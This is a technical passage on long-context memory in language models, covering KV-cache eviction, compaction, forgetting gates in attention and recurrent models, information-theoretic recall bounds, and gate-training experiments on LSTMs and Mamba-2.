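
Park, Choi and Lee tested this on RULER, a set of artificial long-text tasks such as finding planted facts and tracking variables. The texts were about 8,000 tokens long and the cache held 2,048. The programs had to delete entries as the model processed the text, before it reached the question. The table gives accuracy as a share of the same model's accuracy with its full cache.

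| Model | First and latest tokens (StreamingLLM) | Most attended (SnapKV) | Most unusual keys (KeyDiff) | Most unusual values (ValueDiff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 40% | 76% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 19% | 32% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 42% | 63% | 93% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39% | 80% | 89% | 91% |

StreamingLLM's rule, which ignores content, did badly on every model, including Llama, which has strong sinks. Across the seven models with weak sinks, ValueDiff kept 88 to 99 per cent of the full score. But no rule worked on Qwen2.5-7B, so a method that is nearly lossless on one model can fail on another.

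Gu, Yang and colleagues train a small network to do the scoring. It gives each entry a gate $g_j$, and during training the layer adds $\log g_j$ to that entry's attention score before the softmax. As the gate approaches 0, the logarithm approaches minus infinity and the entry's weight passes to the others, just as if the entry had been deleted. If every gate has the same value, that value cancels in the softmax and the gates have no effect. In their first attempt, training settled near this solution, which doesn't rank the entries, and the model scored 4 on RULER, compared with 70 with the full cache.

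Fixing the total weight of the evictable gates, so that entries had to compete for it, then raised the score to 45. Training the gates to match the full model's predictions instead of the actual next token raised it to 59, and dividing the cache among heads according to need raised it to 68. In the larger Qwen3-8B, the finished method kept a quarter of the cache and scored 90.1, 3.7 points below the full cache.

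Part of that result comes from grouping the evicted entries, averaging their keys and values, and putting the averages back into the cache. *MomentKV* (Li, Li and Lan, 2026) similarly keeps running statistics of the deleted tokens to approximate what they would have contributed. Both methods keep exact records of some tokens and combine the rest into a lossy mixture, as a recurrent state does with all tokens.

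### Summaries and notes

The AI companies now recommend replacing old text with a summary, which they call compaction. In Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude summarises the older turns, and the latest turns can stay word for word. An early 2026 version, described in Anthropic's *Compaction*, started summarising at 150,000 tokens by default. Its largest windows allowed a million tokens, but it started earlier partly because models use a crowded window less well.

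In an example in Anthropic's *Context editing*, compaction shrinks a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens to 2,000 or 3,000. The default instructions call for a summary of the task, the current state, discoveries, next steps and the user's preferences. The guide describes compaction as a poor fit for tasks that need precise recall of early details.

OpenAI's compaction returns an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning into the next request in fewer tokens. Developers can't read it, so they can't check whether it kept a particular fact. The version of Anthropic's tool that runs on the developer's machine produces a plain-text summary.

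Long tasks may need compaction several times, and each new summary then draws on the previous one. If each summary has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five of them. This probability shrinks as it would under a retention factor applied about once every 100,000 tokens, but a detail left out of a summary disappears completely instead of fading gradually.

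A more selective tool removes only the results of old tool calls, such as file contents or web search results. By default, Anthropic's version starts when the input passes 100,000 tokens and keeps the three latest results. It replaces each removed result with a placeholder, so the removal is visible to the model. Before clearing starts, Claude receives a warning and can write notes to files outside the window, which it can reopen later.

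### One conversation under each method

For example, an assistant with a 10,000-token window might be 14,000 tokens into a conversation about a holiday. The user gave a booking code once, at token 1,000, and has mentioned the destination throughout. The user also turned down five hotels, two in the first 4,000 tokens and three later, and changed the departure time at token 13,500. The table shows what the assistant can still answer.

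| Method | Booking code | Destination | Number of hotels turned down | New departure time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut of the oldest 4,000 tokens | No | Yes | Three, which is wrong | Yes |
| Sliding window of 10,000 in every layer | Only if later tokens picked it up | Yes | Three for certain, five at best | Yes |
| Eviction down to 10,000 entries | Only if its entries scored high | Yes | Uncertain | Yes, if recent tokens are exempt |
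| Summary, with the last 5,000 tokens word for word | Only if the summary copied it | Yes | Only if the summary kept count | Yes |
| Summary, plus a stored transcript the assistant can search | Yes, if it searches | Yes | Yes, if it searches | Yes |

The hard cut gives the most misleading answer, since the assistant can count three hotels in the remaining text and nothing there shows that the number is wrong. Under the next three methods, whether the assistant can give the booking code depends on what the model or the software kept before anyone asked for it.

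The last method avoids this because the text still exists outside the model. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default, and items saved in a conversation have no 30-day limit. In Anthropic's chat product, Claude can consult the full history even after it has summarised earlier messages. The software only has to put the relevant passage back into the window, and the model computes new keys and values from the exact words.

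A faded state can't be restored from itself. For example, if a state is a single number and the retention factor is 0.5, an old state of 5 followed by a write of 1 gives 3.5, but so does an old state of 3 followed by a write of 2. The old state therefore can't be determined from 3.5 alone. A recurrent model can reread stored text, or the software can save copies of the state along the way, but the information then comes from that outside storage. Similarly, an evicted cache entry can't be recovered from the remaining entries unless they duplicate it.

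### Soft limits in the attention scores

A transformer can also let old tokens fade without deleting them. All the cuts inside the attention layer, hard and soft, amount to adding a number to the score of token $j$ when token $i$ looks it up:

| Method | Number added to the score |
|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0 inside the window, minus infinity outside |
| Eviction | 0 for kept entries, minus infinity for deleted ones |
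| ALiBi | $-m\,(i-j)$ |
| Forgetting Transformer | $\log f_{j+1} + \log f_{j+2} + \dots + \log f_i$ |

ALiBi (attention with linear biases), a 2021 method, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the token's distance, with a fixed slope $m$ for each head. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, each step of distance multiplies a token's weight by $e^{-m}$ before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. With $m = 0.01$, a token 500 steps back loses 5 points of score and keeps 0.7 per cent of its weight before rescaling. The penalty does not depend on the text's content. ALiBi was meant to help models handle texts longer than those they were trained on, but Xiao and colleagues saw MPT models, which use it, break down on vastly longer texts.

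Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, make the penalty depend on the text. Each head computes a forget gate for every token, $f_t = \sigma(w_f \cdot x_t + b_f)$, as an LSTM does but from the current token only. The output is

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} F_{ij}\, \exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt d)\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} F_{ij}\, \exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}, \qquad F_{ij} = f_{j+1} \times f_{j+2} \times \dots \times f_i$$

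The factor $F_{ij}$ is the retained fraction from the recurrent models. Because it is inside the softmax, it can be moved into the exponent, where the product of gates becomes the sum of logarithms in the table. ALiBi is the special case in which every gate in a head equals $e^{-m}$. *Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) therefore describes the design as a transformer layer with selective exponential decay. The penalty takes little compute because the model can keep a running total of the logarithms and subtract one entry from another to get the penalty for any pair of tokens.

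Fading has a milder effect here than in a recurrent state. Suppose an old token has a score of 10 and 1,000 newer tokens each have a score of 0. Without gates, the old token gets 96 per cent of the weight. If a gate of 0.01 follows it and the other gates stay at 1, its weight falls to 18 per cent, whereas Mamba-2 would cut its contribution to 1 per cent of its previous size. If the query matched the old token more closely, with a score of 15, the weight would rise to 97 per cent. The key and value are still stored exactly, so a sufficiently specific query can outweigh a lot of forgetting.

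Lin and colleagues trained models with 760 million parameters on about 48 billion tokens, in sequences of 16,384 tokens. They built the Forgetting Transformer and the ordinary transformer in two designs each, a plain one taken from the LLaMA models and a "Pro" one with extra components common in recurrent models. The table gives average accuracy on short tasks and the unweighted mean score on 14 long-text tasks from the LongBench benchmark.

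| Model | Short tasks | Long-text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting Transformer, Pro | 50.9 | 21.4 |
| Transformer, Pro | 50.4 | 21.2 |
| Forgetting Transformer, plain | 49.8 | 18.3 |
| Transformer, plain | 49.1 | 17.2 |
| Mamba-2 | 50.2 | 13.7 |
| HGRN2, another gated recurrent model | 49.5 | 11.7 |
| DeltaNet | 48.0 | 12.6 |

The gates made little difference to the transformers on either measure. The recurrent models kept up on short tasks but fell well behind on long ones. Their prediction error stopped falling after about 10,000 tokens of context, while the Forgetting Transformer's kept falling over the whole training length. Within that length, the Forgetting Transformer found a planted fact almost every time, and the recurrent models did poorly. The size of this gap depends on the set-up, since DeltaNet did much better at finding a planted number in tests by Oh and colleagues, which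 used a larger model and shorter texts.

Smaller models of 360 million parameters show what the gates contribute. The table gives their perplexity over 16,384 tokens, with and without rotary position encoding, which an ordinary transformer uses to represent each token's position.

| Design | Gates only | Position encoding only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.25 | 7.49 | 7.19 | 29.30 |
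| Pro | 6.62 | 6.82 | 6.63 | 7.40 |

The gates can replace the position encoding because they already make older tokens weigh less. They outperform it by about 3 per cent in both designs, roughly as much as the Pro design loses without its output gates. Gates whose values depend on the text also outperformed gates with fixed or learned constant values, including the ALiBi case, at every setting Lin and colleagues tried.

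The advantage grew with the training length but shrank as the models and their training data grew. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models handle long contexts better and so have less need to forget. Since 760 million parameters is small for a language model, the gain could be even smaller at commercial scale. The gates don't save memory by themselves, because the model still stores every key and value. Lin and colleagues propose using them to decide what to skip or evict, and *Adaptive Computation Pruning for the Forgetting Transformer* (2025) pursues the skipping idea.

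## Proofs about what a fixed-size memory can recall

A better gate or eviction rule could have prevented many of the losses described so far. Others are unavoidable, because a fixed-size memory has only a fixed number of possible contents.

Suppose a text consists of random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a typical size. Identifying one token takes $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, so a string of $n$ tokens takes $15.6n$ bits. A state of $M$ bits can take $2^M$ values. Once $15.6n$ exceeds $M$, there are more strings than values, so at least two strings must produce the same state, and the model can't tell them apart afterwards.

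### Copying a string

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turn this counting argument into a theorem about copying. The model reads $L$ random tokens and a marker, and must then repeat the string exactly. If there are $D$ different tokens and the state has $|S|$ possible contents, then every model with a fixed-size state fails with probability

$$\text{error} > 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

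After the marker, the state determines everything the model writes, so $|S|$ states can produce at most $|S|$ different outputs. The model can therefore copy at most $|S|$ of the $D^L$ equally likely strings. If the state is one bit too small, the model fails on at least half of the strings, and if it is ten bits too small, the model copies at most one in a thousand.

The theorem allows any number of parameters and any amount of computation per token, so it covers LSTMs, Mamba and RWKV. But it concerns a strict task, in which the tokens are random and a copy with a single wrong token counts as a failure.

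Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies text by finding the earlier occurrence of the latest $n$ tokens and outputting the token that followed, much as ROSA does. The method fails only if some run of $n$ tokens occurs twice, which for random tokens has a probability below $L^2/D^n$. With $L = 1{,}000$ tokens, a vocabulary of $D = 50{,}000$ and $n = 3$, that is less than one in 100 million. The transformer is still consistent with the counting argument because its KV cache grows with the text.

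### One question at the end

Users rarely ask a model to repeat a whole document, but *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves a similar limit for questions with a one-token answer. The tasks include naming the token at a given position and naming the token that followed another one. On long enough texts, every recurrent model fails at these tasks if its memory grows less than in proportion to the text's length. A transformer of constant size can solve them if the precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of that length.

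In this argument, Alice runs the model over the text and gives the final state to Bob, who then feeds in a question and reads the answer. Alice doesn't know the question, so the same state has to work for every question. Bob could ask for the token at position 1, then start again from the same state and ask for position 2, and so on until he had the whole text. The state must therefore contain about as many bits as the text. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, does not help because those tokens follow from the state and the question and add no information about the text.

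The limit also affects tasks that do not look like recall, such as deciding whether a network of dots and lines is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two dots. Suppose Alice has the bits 0101. She draws one dot for each bit, plus a hub for 0 and a hub for 1, and joins each dot to the hub for its bit. Bob then adds a line between two neighbouring dots. The line joins the two groups into a tree if the bits differ, and closes a loop within one group if they are equal. Bob can test every neighbouring pair from the same state, so a model that always answered correctly would have to remember where the bits change along the whole string.

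Wen and colleagues point out that recurrent models can still retrieve information from short texts. The theorem limits them to texts whose length is proportional to the size of their state, and it assumes that they read the text only once. With chain of thought and either a tool for searching their input or a single attention layer at the end, they could solve any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

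### A bound that includes truncated transformers

Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, extends the counting argument to models that sometimes answer wrongly. A text contains $n$ facts, each linking a key to a random value from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. If the model answers correctly with probability $\alpha$, and its state has $M$ bits, then

$$n \le \frac{M}{\alpha \log_2 V - 1}$$

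This bound follows from two standard results in information theory. Nothing computed from the state can contain more information about the text than the state does, and a guess that is right with probability $\alpha$ carries at least $\alpha \log_2 V - 1$ bits about the answer. At 90 per cent accuracy with a vocabulary of 50,000, each fact takes up at least 13 bits of the state.

Zhou presents the result as a conflict between three goals: constant work per token, a state of constant size, and recall that grows in proportion to the text. But the proof uses only the last two. Zhou's example of a model that achieves those two rereads the text from outside storage, which takes more work but also means the text is still stored somewhere. The formula's denominator is positive only if the accuracy exceeds $1/\log_2 V$, about 6 per cent here, although Zhou states the theorem for any accuracy above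 guessing. A sharper version of the same inequality closes this gap.

The bound depends only on the number of bits the model carries forward, so it also applies to a transformer with a capped KV cache. Wen and colleagues include StreamingLLM in their definition of a recurrent model. Zhou shows that a model combining recurrent layers with a fixed attention window can recall at most a fixed number of facts. The limit also applies to compaction, since a 3,000-token summary can specify at most 3,000 random tokens, however long the conversation it replaces.

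Unlike a recurrent state, a cache keeps a separate record of each token, which the attention layer can look up individually. In Qwen3.5-4B, each record takes 16,384 numbers of 16 bits, or about 262,000 bits, although 15.6 bits would identify the token. A cache for 4,096 tokens therefore has enough bits to identify some 69 million random tokens, but truncation leaves exact records of only the latest 4,096.

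### How loose the bound is

The counting bound is far above what recurrent models achieve in practice. Mamba-2 780M, a small model with 780 million parameters, has a state of about 19.3 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they could in principle hold some 20 million random tokens. Ordinary prose would take less space because much of it is predictable. A model with a perplexity of 5.4, which Llama-2-13B reached on a book, needs on average about 2.4 bits to specify the next token. At that rate, the same state could hold more than 120 million tokens if the model used every bit perfectly.

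Zhou reports that trained models used less than 0.1 per cent of the capacity the bound allows. This is weak evidence that the models waste capacity, because the tests were very small. One of the Mamba models had 65,536 bits of state, enough for 18,724 facts by the formula, and recalled one fact. But the vocabulary had only 32 tokens, every key had to be different, and the longest texts had room for only 20 facts, so no model with that much state could have used more than about 0.1 per cent of it. The comparison between models is more useful. In texts of 32 tokens, a gated linear-attention model with the same number of bits recalled nine facts, so how a model uses its state matters as much as the state's size.

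Fading and interference explain much of the gap between the counting bound and practical recall, and both have their own mathematical limits.

### Influence that fades with distance

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, measure a token's influence by how much a small change in it would alter a later output. They prove that in one layer, the influence of token $s$ on output $t$ is at most

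$$C\, e^{-\kappa (t-s)}$$

for some constants $C$ and $\kappa > 0$. The proof assumes that each number in the state has its own retention factor, strictly between 0 and 1, and that the inputs are bounded. Bounded inputs can't push a gate all the way to 1, so there is a largest possible factor $A_{\max}$ below 1. The retained fraction over $n$ steps is then at most $A_{\max}^n$, and $\kappa$ is proportional to $\ln(1/A_{\max})$.

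The theorem establishes that the decay is exponential, but not how fast it is. With $A_{\max} = 0.99999963$, as in the earlier table, the layer satisfies the theorem and still keeps 99.7 per cent of a trace over 8,192 tokens. Wang and colleagues measured influence in Mamba models of several sizes and found that its logarithm fell linearly with distance, both before and during training.

They also trained models to classify small images, read as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Adding random noise to the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67 to 13 per cent, whereas noise in the first 32 lowered it only to 66. A transformer's accuracy fell from 58 to 54 per cent with noise at the end and to 45 with noise at the start.

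Horbatko proves that exponential fading is unavoidable in a stable linear recurrence whose parameters stay fixed, such as S4. Mamba, however, can preserve a fact's influence by keeping its selection gate near 0 until the question arrives. Horbatko's result is consistent with that of Wang and colleagues because the gate never reaches exactly 0, so the influence still fades exponentially, but the rate can be too small to matter. The delta rule falls outside the theorem by Wang and colleagues because it leaves every direction at right angles to the new key unchanged.

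Attention can also weaken the influence of old tokens, even though it stores them exactly. If a query matches $t$ tokens about equally well, each receives a weight of roughly $1/t$. Horbatko's design, Sessa, puts attention inside a recurrence. Each output is a new attention read plus a fraction of a weighted average of earlier outputs, so a token can influence a later output by many routes. If the weights are spread out and the recurrent fraction is small enough, a token's influence at distance $\ell$ is at most a constant times $\ell^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Horbatko also constructs a case that reaches this rate. The table compares the three rates, leaving out constant factors.

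| Distance in tokens | Exponential, factor 0.999 | Evenly spread attention, $1/\ell$ | Power law, $\ell^{-0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 100,000 | about 10⁻⁴¹ % | 0.001% | 0.3% |

All three columns assume that the selection mechanism works badly. In the best case, attention puts nearly all its weight on the right token, and Mamba keeps its gates nearly closed for as long as necessary. Sessa attends to all earlier tokens and its computation grows with the square of the text's length, so it is not a fixed-size memory either.

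In exact arithmetic, fading alone would not destroy information, because a later layer could scale the faded values back up, but rounding makes the loss permanent. Zhou's formula for the remaining precision implies that, with 16-bit numbers and a factor of 0.999 per token, the initial contents are lost completely after about 11,000 tokens.

Keeping every retention factor near 1 also has a drawback. If each step takes a weighted average of the old state and the new token, a factor near 1 makes the state an average of everything so far, and it barely changes from one token to the next. Wang and colleagues call this over-smoothing. They assume that the old state's factor and the new token's weight add up to at most 1 and that the inputs are centred on zero. They then prove that the largest difference between any two states in a text of $T$ tokens is at most $1 - A_{\min}^{T-1}$ times the largest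 difference between inputs, where $A_{\min}$ is the smallest retention factor. With $A_{\min} = 0.9999$ and 8,192 tokens, the multiplier is 0.56. With $A_{\min} = 0.9$ it is practically 1, so the theorem guarantees almost no smoothing.

They therefore tried fixing one retention factor in each channel at 1 and another at 0, and training the rest as usual. The task was to recall a value from a list of key–value pairs.

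| Version of Mamba | Layers | 128 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 82% | 36% |
| Ordinary | 4 | 82% | 34% |
| One factor fixed at 1 | 2 | 95% | 56% |
| One fixed at 1, one at 0 | 4 | 99% | 82% |

For a given number of layers, the fixed factors do not enlarge the state, so the ordinary models had spare capacity that they did not learn to use.

### Interference when one fact is read from many

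Even without any fading, the stored facts disturb one another. Suppose a state holds the sum of $n$ facts, each a value $v_j$ stored under a key $k_j$, where the keys have $N$ entries and the values $D$. To answer a question about fact $i$, the model reads the state with $k_i$ and compares the result with the vector $e_u$ of every token $u$ in the vocabulary. All vectors have length 1. The score of token $u$ is

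$$\text{score}(u) = e_u \cdot v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (k_j \cdot k_i)(e_u \cdot v_j)$$

For the correct token, $e_u$ equals $v_i$, so the first term is 1. For a wrong token, the first term is the overlap between two unrelated vectors, typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$. Each term in the sum is a product of two such overlaps, typically about $1/\sqrt{ND}$.

How these errors add up is decisive. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, distinguish the worst case from the typical one. If all the errors have the same sign, they add up to about $n/\sqrt{ND}$, so guaranteeing correct answers for every possible text requires a state that grows with the square of the number of facts. If their signs are random, most of them cancel and the total is only about $\sqrt{n/(ND)}$. Adding the first term's error gives a typical error of

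$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{n + N}{ND}}$$

The correct token has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, and the largest of $V$ random errors is about $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$ times the typical one, or 4.65 times for 50,000 tokens. Recall is therefore likely when $1/\varepsilon$ is well above 4.65 and unlikely when it is well below. Koren and colleagues give the probability of recall as $\Phi(1/\varepsilon - \sqrt{2 \ln V})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their formula also multiplies $n$ by a constant, which is set to 1 in the table below. The table is for a matrix with $N = 128$ and $D = 64$, or 8,192 numbers.

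| Facts stored | Chance of recalling any one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 200 | 64% |
| 400 | 24% |
| 800 | 5% |

By the counting argument, the same 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each could hold about 8,400 random tokens. When there are many facts, storing them as a plain sum takes about 22 numbers of state per fact, while an ideal code would need one.

Koren and colleagues also found this scheme in trained models. Mamba learns to compress tokens into short vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other, stores the sum, and reads it back by matching. In their tests with 16 facts and a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, the recall of a simplified Mamba followed the predicted curve, and the full model's recall did so after they fitted a constant. They also prove that the state must grow at least in proportion to $n \log V$ in any design, so better methods can improve only the constant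 factor.

In the matrix above, the chance of recall falls to one half at 250 facts. After 2,000 facts it is about 0.4 per cent for every fact, old or new, because nothing fades and the errors keep growing. If the model multiplies the old state by a constant factor before adding each new fact, old facts contribute less error but also become fainter. By the same approximation, the best factor is about 0.995 per fact, which gives the model at least even odds of recalling any of the latest 92 facts, however long the text. This is almost two thirds fewer than the 250 facts it could hold without fading in a short text, but the model can keep working indefinitely. The calculation assumes plain addition, and the delta rule would change it by removing some of the overlapping material.

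### Tracking a changing state

Some tasks require very little storage but many updates in the right order. Suppose a text describes five cups and a long series of swaps, and the model must say where each cup ends up. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so 7 bits are enough to store the current one. But the order of the swaps matters. With three cups arranged ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the same swaps in reverse order gives CAB.

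A recurrent model can in principle handle this one swap at a time. The delta rule performs a swap exactly when its strength is 2, which Complex KDA allows. For example, writing 0 under the key $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ at that strength changes the state $[5 \;\; 7]$ to $[7 \;\; 5]$. At the usual maximum strength of 1, the result is $[6 \;\; 6]$, and the original order is lost.

A transformer processes all the tokens in parallel and has a fixed number of layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, but 1,000 swaps take 10 such rounds and a million take 20, so a long enough series needs more rounds than the model has layers. Circuits of fixed depth, made of gates that can count their inputs, solve the class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length solve the class called NC¹. Transformers of fixed depth fall within TC⁰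 under standard assumptions about numerical precision, while tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹. If the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth can track the cups through arbitrarily long series of swaps without writing down intermediate steps. Most theorists believe they differ, but *Applicative theories can count* (2026) still lists the question as open.

Not all recurrent models have this advantage. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that S4 and Mamba also fall within TC⁰. These models change the old state only by multiplying each of its components by a factor, and the order of those factors doesn't affect their product. RWKV-7 can do more. Peng, Zhang and colleagues proved that, with a fixed number of layers, it can recognise every regular language. This class covers any task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by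 reading one token at a time, including the cups task.

Chain of thought removes the transformer's disadvantage. Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer can imitate any recurrent model of limited size by writing out the computation step by step. If one update of the recurrent model takes $C$ elementary operations, the transformer writes about $C + 1$ tokens to reproduce it. Chain of thought also helps recurrent models, but it cannot restore text that their state has lost.

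### What the proofs imply for trained models

A capacity bound holds for every choice of weights, so training cannot get around it. But it applies to random text and limits a model in practice only when the text contains more information than the state can hold. With a state the size of Mamba-2 780M's, that would take millions of tokens. If such a model forgets a fact after a few thousand tokens, the cause must be its gates, its keys or its training.

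Proofs that a model can do something are weaker evidence about trained models, because they construct the weights by hand and training may never find them. Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer of constant size can recall a token from a text of any length. But in experiments by Oh and colleagues, a trained transformer never found the planted number in texts twice as long as those it was trained on, while DeltaNet found it every time in repetitive filler.

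Jelassi and colleagues tested whether models learn to copy when they have enough memory. They trained models to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, which contain at most about 1,400 bits, or 45 numbers at 32 bits each. Mamba's state was far larger, but Mamba needed about a hundred times as many training examples as the transformers, and an LSTM did not learn the task at all.

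## Training experiments: removing, re-initialising and retraining the gates

If a model has enough state for a task but still fails, training may have set its gates badly. Researchers test this by removing a gate, initialising it at a different value or training on longer text, and then measuring what the model retains. Early experiments used the LSTM, and most since 2024 have used Mamba-2.

### Removing gates from the LSTM

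Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each of which changed a single component. The networks had to identify the speech sound in each short slice of a recording, transcribe handwriting from pen movements, and predict the next notes in Bach chorales. Because a variant may need a different learning rate or network size from the original, they ran 200 trials with random settings for every combination of design and task, 5,400 in all, and based their main comparison on the best tenth of each 200.

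Removing the forget gate by fixing it at 1 made results significantly worse on all three tasks. The only other change that did so was removing the squashing function from the cell's output. Removing either the input gate or the output gate made results worse on speech and handwriting but not on music. Tying the forget gate to the input gate, as the GRU does, made no significant difference on any task. Greff and colleagues suggest that the squashing function protects the rest of the network from a cell value that keeps growing, and that tied gates prevent this growth.

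These sequences had marked ends and were fairly short, averaging 304 slices per recording and 61 steps per chorale. The forget gate is therefore useful for more than the endless streams for which Gers and colleagues introduced it.

The forget gate also needs a suitable starting value. In *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) point out that the usual small random starting weights put the gate near 0.5. They trained networks on stretches of 35 steps, over which a gate of 0.5 shrinks a stored value to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of its original size. A starting bias of 1 leaves 2 × 10⁻⁵, and training can raise the gate further. The GRU beat the ordinary LSTM on nearly every task except language modelling, but the LSTM nearly matched the GRU when its bias started at 1. Even after searching through 10,000 recurrent designs, the researchers recommended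 raising the bias before trying anything more elaborate.

Removing components one at a time showed that the forget gate was extremely important on every task except predicting the next word. This exception is weak evidence about long texts, because the learning signal in the next-word experiment reached back only 35 words.

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, removed everything except the forget gate:

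$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c c_{t-1} + b_c)$$

The network has half as many parameters as an LSTM and outputs its cell state directly. In practice, it is set to write more than it erases, up to 2.7 times as much when a cell has a long memory.

The usual bias of 1 suits only short gaps, so Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby set the biases by Tallec and Ollivier's rule, which lets the longest-lived cells keep 97 per cent of their value over 20 blank inputs. They used the same rule for the LSTM. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

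| Task | Forget gate only | Full LSTM | Plain recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, read pixel by pixel | 99.0% | 98.5% | 10.8% |
| The same digits with the pixels shuffled | 92.5% | 91.0% | 67.8% |
| Types of heartbeat | 89.4% | 87.4% | 73.5% |

The starting bias mattered more than the number of gates in a harder memory test, repeating ten symbols after 500 blank steps. An LSTM with the ordinary starting bias did no better than a network without any memory. It did better with the long-memory bias, and the network with only a forget gate did better still. None of these tasks involves language, and Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby expected the full LSTM to do best at predicting the next word.

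### When Mamba-2 does not learn to forget

The LSTM experiments suggest that a recurrent model needs a forget gate and that the gate should start nearly open. But Chen and colleagues found that Mamba-2's trained gates retain so much that the model fails on long inputs.

In their main test, they hid a five-digit passkey in a text made of a few repeated stock sentences and asked the model for it at the end. They varied the length of the text from about 1,000 to 256,000 tokens and placed the passkey at evenly spaced positions. The models had been trained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. Up to that length, all but the smallest model found the passkey almost every time. Beyond 16,000 tokens, accuracy was poor or zero.

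The failures included passkeys close to the end of the text. Fading would remove old tokens but leave recent ones, so losing both means that the older material interferes with reading the newer. Some heads' gates keep over 99.7 per cent of the first token throughout the training length, which fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues also fed a model only line breaks and tracked its state. In some heads the variance stayed moderate up to the training length and then rose sharply, mostly because of a few channels.

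They then forced the trained model to forget, without retraining it, in two ways. The first multiplies every retention factor by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75. The extra decay alone leaves 44 per cent of a trace after 8,192 tokens and 4 per cent after 32,768. The second simulates a sliding window of $r$ tokens. Because the state is a weighted sum of past writes, the program can subtract the old part:

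$$S_t^{(r)} = S_t - R(t-r,\,t)\; S_{t-r}$$

Here $R(t-r, t)$ is the retained fraction, so the subtraction leaves only what the layer wrote for the latest $r$ tokens. The program has to store the state from $r$ steps ago as well as the current one.

Both methods reduced the error in predicting long texts, but the first increased it on short texts, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its weaker writes. The evidence for over-retention is not conclusive, because LongMamba, an earlier fix, also reduced the error on long texts even though it shrinks Δ, which makes the state fade more slowly. Shrinking Δ also weakens each write, so a head that hardly fades ends up with a smaller state. All three methods may therefore help by making the state less crowded rather than by speeding up forgetting. When Chen and colleagues tried shrinking Δ on the passkey test, accuracy was near zero at every length.

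### The training length needed to learn forgetting

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the state. If the state is large enough to hold everything in a training sequence, the model can predict well without discarding anything, so training does not push it to learn to discard information.

In one experiment, a model with 370 million parameters trained from scratch on sequences of 512 tokens. During training, its passkey accuracy rose for texts shorter than 512 tokens and fell for longer ones. Chen and colleagues compare this trade-off to overfitting.

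Chen and colleagues ran a larger experiment to find the training length at which forgetting appears. They used six model sizes and training lengths of up to 256,000 tokens, training the three smallest models from scratch and continuing to train three released ones. They then gave each model inputs of a million tokens, and counted it as having learned to forget if its prediction error never exceeded twice the highest error within its training length.

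Each size had a threshold, and the thresholds lay close to a straight line. With $N$ as the state size in millions of numbers and lengths in thousands of tokens, the fits for the threshold and for the longest text with at least 95 per cent passkey accuracy are

$$T_{\text{forget}} = 5.172\,N - 4.469, \qquad T_{\text{recall}} = 4.756\,(1.365^{N} - 1) - 0.742$$

The table applies both formulas to four of the models.

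| Parameters | State size | Training length needed to learn forgetting | Passkey range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 2.4 million | 8,000 tokens | 4,500 tokens |
| 130 million | 4.8 million | 20,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
| 370 million | 12.9 million | 62,000 tokens | 258,000 tokens |
| 780 million (projected) | 19.3 million | 95,000 tokens | 1.9 million tokens |

The two laws differ because they describe different kinds of text. In ordinary text, every token adds new information, so the length that overloads a state grows in proportion to the state's size. The filler in the passkey test repeats, so the model has to keep the same five digits however long the text becomes.

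The slope of the line is about 190 numbers of state per token of training text. By the counting argument in the previous section, one 16-bit number is enough to identify a random token, so forgetting becomes worthwhile long before the state runs out of room to identify tokens. We would expect this if interference is the limit.

Both fits have an $R^2$ above 0.999, but they use at most five models, and the exponential has three adjustable constants. The linear fit gives a slightly negative length for the smallest model. The largest model fitted has 370 million parameters, and its passkey range equals the length of the longest text tested. The model with 780 million parameters still handled long inputs badly when trained on sequences shorter than 128,000 tokens, and Chen and colleagues lacked the computing power to go further.

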